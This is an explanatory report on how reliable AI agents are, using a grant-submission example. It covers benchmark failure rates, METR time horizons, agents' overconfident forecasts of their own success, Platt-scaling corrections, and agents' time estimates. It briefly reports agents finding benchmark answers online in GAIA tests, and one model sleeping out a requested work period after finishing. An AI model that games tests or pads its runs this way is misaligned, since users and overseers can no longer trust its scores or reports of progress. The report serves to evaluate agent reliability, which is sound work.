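GAIA and τ-bench cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. The published figure closest to the grant example is probably from OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents use a computer. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for that model at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model can fill in online forms. If the score is read as a success rate, the failure rate p is about 27%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

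Tests of professional work give much higher failure rates. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. On its hardest tier, the average full pass rate was below 1% in June 2026, before the GPT-6 models. According to *AgentTime* (2026), the grader gives partial credit between 0 and 1, and only a score of 1 is a full pass, so an agent can do most of the work on most tasks and still have a pass rate near zero.

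*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

The failure rate depends on how much of the job has to be right. A portal will reject a grant application that is missing any required attachment. But the proposal is already written, and nobody will compare the agent's prose with a colleague's, so a failure rate close to 100% would be much too pessimistic.

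Better agents may also fail in ways that are harder to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that appear only when several sources are combined. An agent could miss a university business office's internal deadline in the same way if it is announced on a different website from the funder's.

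Even on very easy questions, models do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Every original question was one that at least one model had already got wrong, so these rates understate how well models do on easy questions in general. The test involves no tools, but 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which is a concern for an agent that works from screenshots of web pages.

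### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as the time people need rises. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Both describe how long a person would need, which may be very different from how long the agent runs.

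The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14 to 1.

A user with a deadline would usually want better than an 80% chance of success. METR's curve is logistic, so multiplying the time a task takes a human by a fixed factor always divides the odds of success by the same amount. For GPT-5, going from even odds to 4 to 1 (80%) shortened the task by a factor of 5.5. Reaching 9 to 1 (90%) would make the task about 15 times shorter than at even odds, or about nine minutes of human time.

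That extrapolation is probably too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so shorter tasks in that range are hardly any easier for an AI. A nine-minute task might be little safer to give GPT-5 than a 25-minute one.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If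 it is 40 hours, and Astra's 50% and 80% horizons have the same ratio as Opus 4.6's, Astra's 80% horizon is about 2.9 hours. The administrator needs five hours for the grant, so the agent's chance of failure, p, would be somewhat above 20%, even though the task is only an eighth of a work week.

The inputs to that calculation are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction to the fitting method lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by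 a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon, but a user relying on one model for one task needs to know that model's horizon.

Horizons on real work may also be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what METR's chart would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap for the grant is probably smaller, because Naam extrapolated the implied horizons from a general capability score and because research at an AI company is messier than a web form. But a fraction of that gap would be enough to push p well above 20%.

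### A first estimate for the grant, and where it misleads

OSWorld 2.0 gives a p of about 27% and the time horizon gives a little over 20%. Both are far above the researcher's threshold, though neither was measured on grant submissions. At 27%, doing without the administrator costs $5,400 on average, compared with $1,140 for reserving their time. Even if the true risk were only a fifth of that, 5.4%, the researcher should still reserve the administrator's time. A rough base rate is therefore enough here, but it would not be if the help cost $4,500, because the threshold would then be 25% and a difference of a few percentage points in p could change the decision.

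One reason the estimate could be wrong is that benchmark tasks are tidier than users' requests. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests of paid digital work and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Users also give bad advice. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to the requests in existing benchmarks. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.5's score fell from 89.1% to 68.8% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 89.2% to 79.2%. A researcher who tells the agent to reuse last year's budget form, when the funder has replaced it, could unknowingly double or triple the risk of failure.

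Agents may also fail at the parts of a task that call for judgment, and success rates from easily checked tasks are a poor guide to that risk. METR's November update included some open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. An agent that reliably copies a budget into a form, which is easy to check, may still choose the wrong funding category.

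Updates can make an old rate wrong in either direction. A newer model usually succeeds more often, but Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Changes to the harness can also affect the rate. While auditing its GAIA set-up, the team discovered that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, which made agents look worse than they were. It also found that agents could access the correct answers, sometimes by opening a website that hosted them, which inflated their results. A user who saw only the final percentage could not have known about either problem.

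Some failures have little to do with the model. In the Princeton tests, the simulated faults barely lowered most agents' success rates, which suggests that a brief glitch in the portal may not matter much. That result is less relevant to a login that needs a code from the researcher's phone. If there is a 10% chance that nobody supplies the code, as assumed earlier, p would rise from 27% to 34%.

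The best correction to the benchmark figure is a record of the agent's own submissions, but a short record is weak evidence. An agent with a 10% failure rate will complete five submissions without a failure 59% of the time. A user would need about 90 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3.3%. Until then, the user can combine the benchmark with the record by treating the benchmark as a small number of imaginary tries. If the researcher's university counts the benchmark's 27% failure rate as ten tries with 2.7 failures, and the agent then fails once in 20 real submissions, the new estimate is 3.7 out of 30, or about 12%. The weight of ten is a judgment about how similar the benchmark is to the job. A major change to the model or the portal is a good reason to give the old submissions less weight too.

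## Coding agents asked whether they will succeed

A benchmark or a record of past submissions gives the same failure rate for every application. An agent that has read this funder's instructions might give a better estimate, for instance if it notices that the portal requires a form it has never seen. So on Monday the researcher could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Two experiments examined such forecasts in detail, both on programming tasks, where a set of tests shows whether the agent succeeded.

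In 2022, before this question was put to agents, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied whether language models can tell which questions they will answer correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found large enough models roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts, but that training on human feedback could make the models' stated confidence less reliable. Current models do fairly well on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of about 0.07 over roughly 600 questions, meaning their confidence typically differed from the actual share of right answers by about 7 percentage points. A human tester did better.

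Whether an agent will complete a task is harder to predict than whether a model will answer a question correctly, because the task depends on many steps and on tools and websites that the model doesn't control.

### Forecasts before and after 100 software tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix or extend a real software project. The solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files, and a run takes up to about 15 minutes.

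A separate copy of the same model made the forecasts. Before the work, this copy could read the task and the project's files but couldn't run code or change anything. After the work, it read the finished patch (the proposed code change) and estimated the chance that it was correct, without seeing the test results. For a forecast made on Monday, using a separate copy hardly matters, because the working agent hasn't done anything yet that the copy could have missed.

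| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

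All the average forecasts were at least 20 percentage points too high. Forecasts made before and after the work had Brier scores from 0.33 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Across all the methods, 62% of the forecasts for tasks that failed were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for tasks that succeeded were below 30%.

The forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it for all three models, although the copy had less information. The difference may be due to chance. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the 95% intervals for AUROC are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Still, these results do not suggest that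 the researcher would get a better forecast by waiting until the agent has filled in the application, and a forecast on Monday leaves time to act.

One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The forecast before the work was a 45% chance of success, and the main risk listed was that the agent might not know the exact name for the setting in Chromium, the underlying software. The forecast rose to 82% after a review of the patch, with the comment that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads the reviewer to focus on how the code looks instead of what made the task difficult.

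A single example can't establish that explanation, but the same thing could easily happen with a grant. On Monday the agent might say that it doesn't know whether the university has to approve the budget first. By Wednesday the application looks finished because every field is full, but nobody has answered the question. The researcher should keep Monday's reason for doubt in mind even if the agent's later forecast is higher.

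### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt after the work, which told the reviewer to look for flaws, such as unusual inputs that would break the patch, before estimating the chance of success. Another patch that failed was for a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which search results had to include an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later part of the program would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

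Across all 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is trivial next to the researcher's $600 fallback.

Some of the improvement comes from lower forecasts on all tasks, whether they succeeded or failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on tasks that had succeeded and by 12 on tasks that had failed, so the prompt brought the average closer to the actual success rate without helping to identify the failures. The other two models' forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and by 16 compared with 8 for Claude. This would be useful if it is real, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

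Asking several models doesn't look like a good substitute, because a researcher learns very little from getting confident answers from three chatbots. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases (counting forecasts above 50% as a yes), but they were right in only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed less often, in 44% of cases, but were right in 38% of those.

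Prompting the working agent to check its own work may not be enough. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the instructions and set-up of agents built on Qwen3.5 models, which had to find and run specialist software for four scientific tasks. Asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it checked, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. In the main experiments, the information given to the agents affected results more than any other factor, and giving them more of it also improved calibration. For the grant, this suggests that giving the agent the funder's full instructions and access to the portal's validation check would help more than telling it to be careful.

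### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both models' forecasts of their own success and the decisions the models based on those forecasts.

Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The team asked each model how likely it was to solve the problem in one attempt, and warned it that agreeing and then failing would lead to "a very costly mistake". They turned off hidden reasoning, which could have let a model solve the problem before giving its forecast. Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at giving higher likelihoods to the problems they went on to solve. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to be better at telling these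 problems apart from the ones they failed, but there was no such trend in the other two families.

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution paid $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. All the original models could solve half the problems, and all of them failed the other half. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would therefore break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The team ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems.

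If a model forecasts an 80% chance of success, its expected gain from accepting the contract is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so it should accept. If the true chance is 50%, the expected gain is zero. Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' choices followed this reasoning. For each level of past earnings, they looked for a forecast cut-off above which the model accepted offers and below which it declined them. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a cut-off, and the cut-offs were consistent with maximising expected utility for someone who dislikes risk. The models' decisions were therefore roughly rational given their forecasts, but still poor because the forecasts were too high.

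This matters if a developer lets the agent decide when to warn. An agent might follow a good rule, such as warning the user whenever the chance of failure is above 3.3%, and still give no warning because it forecasts a 99% chance of success. A more cautious rule would help a little, but the forecast itself needs correcting.

Experience helped only some models. After each contract it accepted, a model learned whether it had succeeded, and it was prompted to take particular note of past failures. By the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly learned to decline more often. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, but its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate and it got no better at telling which contracts it would succeed at.

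The team also left out problems that only some of the models could solve, which made it unusually easy to tell the problems that all the models could solve from those that none could. A real grant application is more likely to resemble the problems that were left out.

### Why confidence fell in one experiment and rose in the other

Both teams also asked for forecasts while the work was going on, and their results seem to conflict.

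| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the forecast | A separate copy, reading a partial record | The working agent |
| When | After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | After every tool call, up to 70 |
| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Models | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ten set-ups of OpenAI and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
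| Average confidence | Fell for all three | Rose for every Claude Sonnet model; fell substantially only for GPT-4o |

No model appears in both experiments, so the difference in results could be due entirely to the models. The questions also differed. The separate copy read a record cut off at the halfway point, so it saw unfinished work, and it was prompted to look for signs of confusion. The working agent could see its plan and its own earlier forecasts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rates, suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. That would explain why confidence rises in the agent doing the work, but testing it would require asking both the agent and a separate copy about the same run, which neither team did.

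For a user, whether an agent's forecast rises or falls matters less than whether the change helps predict the outcome. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, it mostly didn't. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. It looked well calibrated around the middle only because the falling average was passing the true success rate of 27%. Forecasts for successful and failed attempts fell together and stayed within about 5 points of each other.

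The working agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment gave somewhat better signals early on. At first, Claude Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose. Later, their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly as they worked. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the rest.

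A late forecast can also look informative just because the attempt is nearly over. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence can rank attempts correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because it is about to end. On Wednesday the researcher wants to know whether this attempt is going well. Lin and colleagues ran four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

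So if the grant agent's confidence rises from 70% on Monday to 85% on Wednesday, the researcher shouldn't release the administrator. Asking the agent a narrower question, such as whether it can finish within its remaining budget, may give a better warning.

### Correcting forecasts with past outcomes

If an agent's forecasts are reliably too high, a developer can lower them. *Platt scaling* is a standard way of doing this. The developer collects past forecasts together with what happened and fits a curve that turns each stated forecast f into a corrected one:

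log-odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of f

The log-odds of a probability f is the natural logarithm of f/(1 − f), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The number a moves all the forecasts up or down, and b spreads them out or squeezes them together. Fitting means finding the a and b that make the past outcomes most likely.

An agent with the same averages as GPT-5.2-Codex would forecast a 73% chance of success after the work and succeed 35% of the time. Its forecasts barely distinguish successes from failures, so the fit will compress them into a narrow range. With a made-up b of 0.2, the a that turns 73% into 35% is about −0.82. A forecast of 90% then becomes 41% and a forecast of 50% becomes 31%, which narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 10.

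Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. A user would probably see a higher error on new tasks, because chance alone would typically move a 35% success rate by about 5 percentage points in a new batch of 100.

Platt scaling doesn't help distinguish tasks an agent will complete from tasks it will fail. As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If an agent always forecast 35% and succeeded 35% of the time, its Brier score would be 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. A correction can lower GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 0.40 to roughly that level, but a much lower score would require forecasts that separate successes from failures.

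Some of the information needed to predict whether an agent will succeed may already be inside the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small coding models at the points where they chose an action, and trained a simple classifier to predict success from it. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across three kinds of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, a more common source of confidence estimates. But the classifier used activity from the whole attempt, so it cannot warn a user before the attempt ends. Building it also requires access to the model's internals.

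A correction also depends on the tasks it was fitted to. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on long programming jobs. Across all the models' attempts, the success rate was 15.0% on jobs to make code faster and 2.9% on jobs to upgrade to a new version of some software. If an agent made similar raw forecasts for both, a correction fitted to the first kind would put its success on the second about five times too high. A correction fitted to code repairs is almost no use to the grant researcher, so the university would have to fit one to its own submissions.

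### Newer models and the same high score

Neither Kaddour's nor Barkan's team tested the models that people use now. The preliminary studies in *AgentTime* include some later models and suggest that the size and even the direction of the error can change from one model to the next. The agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and documentation, then rated their work from 0 to 100. Their official score was the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed. The rating is therefore an estimate of the finished work's quality, not a probability of success.

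Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its work by 7 points and Claude Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15, according to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post about the same project. Opus 5 gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

Adding the errors to the actual scores gives average self-ratings of roughly 85% for Opus 4.8 (which scored 65%), 80% for GPT-5.5 (61%), 89% for Sol (82%) and 82% to 86% for Opus 5 (97%). The models seem to rate their work somewhere in the eighties regardless of how well they did, although the older and newer pairs answered the question under slightly different conditions. A model that does this is overconfident while it is weak and becomes underconfident once it is good enough, which may explain why Opus 5 looks modest. Self-ratings can still be far too high on a single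 task. When Opus 5 and Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, both detected that it had gone poorly and guessed about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

This complicates recalibration. A developer who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's ratings, and kept doing so after switching to Opus 5, would get ratings more than 30 points too low. Like a record of past submissions, a correction must be based on new outcomes when the model changes.

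### Whether a poor forecast is worth giving

One could reasonably object that forecasts this bad shouldn't reach users at all, because a precise-looking 99% could persuade someone to drop a fallback they would otherwise keep. In the grant example, a researcher who believes a 99% forecast will skip the administrator. At the computer-use benchmark's failure rate of 27%, skipping costs $4,260 more on average than booking. If the researcher usually books the administrator anyway, giving no forecast would have been better.

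The harm from an overconfident forecast depends on the user's threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast of 73% was 38 points too high, but it still implies a 27% chance of failure, far above the researcher's threshold of 3.3%, so the researcher would correctly book the administrator. If the only available help were a consultant who charges $9,000, the threshold would be 50%, and the researcher would decline because the forecast risk is only 27%. But if the true risk is 65%, as it was for that model's coding tasks, declining would cost $13,000 on average, compared with $10,300 for hiring the consultant.

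A corrected average would lead to the right choice in both cases. Without a forecast, the researcher has to guess the chance of failure, and people who have only seen an agent do well on easy jobs may guess far too low. So the objection is a good reason to withhold raw forecasts, but a weak reason to withhold all forecasts.

For most users, the corrected average adds little to the agent's past failure rate, which the developer could print without asking the agent anything. The best AUROC for any model before starting work was 0.64, which roughly allows an alarm that catches 60% of failures but also goes off on 40% of successes. If 27% of tasks fail overall, 36% fail after an alarm and 20% fail when there is none. The researcher with a 3.3% threshold would book the administrator either way.

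The alarm is useful only to someone whose threshold falls between 20% and 36%. If help costs $4,500, the threshold is 25%. On average, always paying for help then costs $5,040, never paying costs $5,400, and paying only after an alarm costs $4,527. The alarm therefore saves about $500 compared with always paying, but this depends on an AUROC that could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78, and on the alarm working as well for grant portals as for code. The evidence that it would isn't encouraging, since the most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tests had an AUROC of only 0.54.

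On present evidence, the number in Monday's warning should come mainly from the record of similar tasks, with only a small adjustment for the agent's own forecast. The agent's reasons may be more useful than its number. If the agent says it doesn't know which budget form the funder currently accepts, the researcher can find out on Monday afternoon, whereas "45%" alone gives the researcher little to act on.

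## Agents asked how long a task will take

An agent can fill in the grant application perfectly and still miss the deadline by submitting it at 18:00 on Friday. The researcher's probability of failure, p, therefore has to include the chance that the agent completes the application correctly but too late. A forecast of whether the agent will succeed leaves this out unless the question mentions the deadline, so the researcher also needs to know how long the agent will take.

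*AgentTime* asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to read 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and forecast how many minutes they would take to do each one. The tasks covered coding, computer use, research and difficult exam questions. In a separate session, the team ran the same agent on the same task with no time limit and timed it externally. Two other sets of experiments tested whether agents could work for a requested time and whether they could estimate afterwards how long a run had taken.

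| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average overestimate | about 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Typical error | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

The typical error is the geometric mean of the factors by which forecasts missed, in either direction. A 30-minute forecast for a 10-minute run and a 10-minute forecast for a 30-minute run both count as a threefold error. These two errors cancel out in the average overestimate, so it is smaller than the typical error.

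Agents have become better at telling long tasks from short ones. In an earlier study by the same team, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for almost every program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long. The three newer agents' forecasts rise roughly in proportion to the actual runtime.

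Some of the estimates may look too long only because the agent stopped before finishing the task. The timer stopped when the agent ended its session, whether or not it had succeeded. In the earlier study, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes when rebuilding programs, while Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and passed more of the hidden tests.

### People expect to finish sooner than they do

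People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long a task will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only 29.7% finished by the date they gave as their best estimate. Only 48.7% finished by the date they predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

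Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects have run late. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of the students' thoughts were about how they would do the work and only 7% were about past experiences. In another experiment, some students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, then described how the same thing could happen this time. On average their predictions were almost exactly right, and 60% finished by the predicted time, compared with 29.3% of students who had no such prompt. Their individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 days without the prompt, but were now as likely to be too long as too short.

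The contrast with agents arises partly because the two studies timed different things. In that last experiment, the assignment was a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students without the prompt expected to finish it in 5.5 days and took 6.8, so nearly all of the delay came from other things in their lives. *AgentTime* timed uninterrupted runs, in which the agent had nothing else to do and nobody to wait for. An agent could therefore overestimate its working time on the grant and still predict a submission date that is far too early, if it doesn't account for the two days the business office needs to approve the budget.

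### What a model can know about its own speed

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model does not perceive time passing as it does this, and its instructions don't normally include the speed of its hardware. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, but the text would be the same. The model's training text includes a lot about how long tasks take people, which gives it some basis for a guess, but not a very relevant one.

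Garikaparthi tested four older models on 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. On six longer tasks with tools, such as building a landing page, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. The models also seemed to judge time by how difficult a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice. Many of the differences were too small to affect a deadline, though (9.4 seconds against 10.1 in one pair).

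In the preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol forecast about three times as long. This suggests that the models adjust for being faster than people, but not by enough. Letting them read a program's documentation or try the program first did not consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's longer. An agent that looks around the funder's portal on Monday may therefore find obstacles without forecasting its runtime any better.

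Agents can judge how long a finished run took much more easily than they can predict it, because tools report their running times and files and logs carry timestamps. *AgentTime* asked each agent how long its finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. With the full record available, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When timestamps and other clues were removed, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions, which leave little evidence of how long they took. Without those questions, the typical errors were between 1.4 and 2.0. With a tool that gave the elapsed time, the agents' estimates were almost exact.

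An agent with a clock can measure how much time has passed, but it still has to estimate how much work is left, which is the harder part of a forecast.

### Working for a requested time

Working for a requested time is a separate skill from forecasting how long a task will take. *AgentTime* also told the agents to work on each task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with 1.77 for Sol and 2.86 for Fable. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, and Fable ended 4%. Yet Fable was slightly better than Astra at forecasting. An agent can meet a requested time by checking the clock and stopping, without knowing how long the task needs.

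Fable mostly worked for as long as it judged the task needed, regardless of how much time the team requested. When the team asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. The difference remained when the team ran each model in the other's harness, so it comes mainly from the models. Fable also tended to check the clock only after it had done some thinking. In one run with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes.

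If an agent does keep to time, the researcher can set a time limit and rely less on a forecast. They could ask Astra to work for two hours and then hand over whatever it has, which would leave the administrator most of the week. But a five per cent margin is loose for a fixed deadline. An agent that is given eight hours from 9:00 on Friday and runs 4% over submits at about 17:19.

An agent that runs for the requested time may not work for all of it. The team read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had used tools and finished on time. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 24, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. If a researcher asks for two days of work on the grant, a running agent is not evidence of progress. The application could be finished but sit unsubmitted for most of that time,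 or the agent could be waiting because it wrongly believes it has finished.

The extra time often made no difference to the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to spend 15 minutes and 100% when asked to spend an hour.

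### Acting on a deadline

Even an agent that knows the deadline may not act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when every message also gave the seconds remaining.

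The agents' offers were about as good in both conditions, so the improvement came from accepting them in time. The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes. A model can count the messages in a conversation but can't work out from them how many minutes have passed.

The best form of reminder depended on the model. For GPT-5.1, a repeated instruction to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, although it contained no information about the time. Repeating the original limit at every turn helped much less. Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate the remaining time before each move. This raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with a countdown in the same batch of runs, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with this instruction than with no help. GPT-4.1 reached the most deals of any model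 tested, 44.7% without the countdown and 72.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely reached a deal either way, which may just mean that it negotiated badly.

These negotiations lasted minutes and the grant takes days, so the percentages won't apply to it. The results still suggest that writing "due Friday at 17:00" in Monday's request is not enough. The harness can add the current time and the hours left before noon on Friday to every message the agent reads, and tell it at a set time to stop and call the researcher. A developer would need to test the wording on the model in use.

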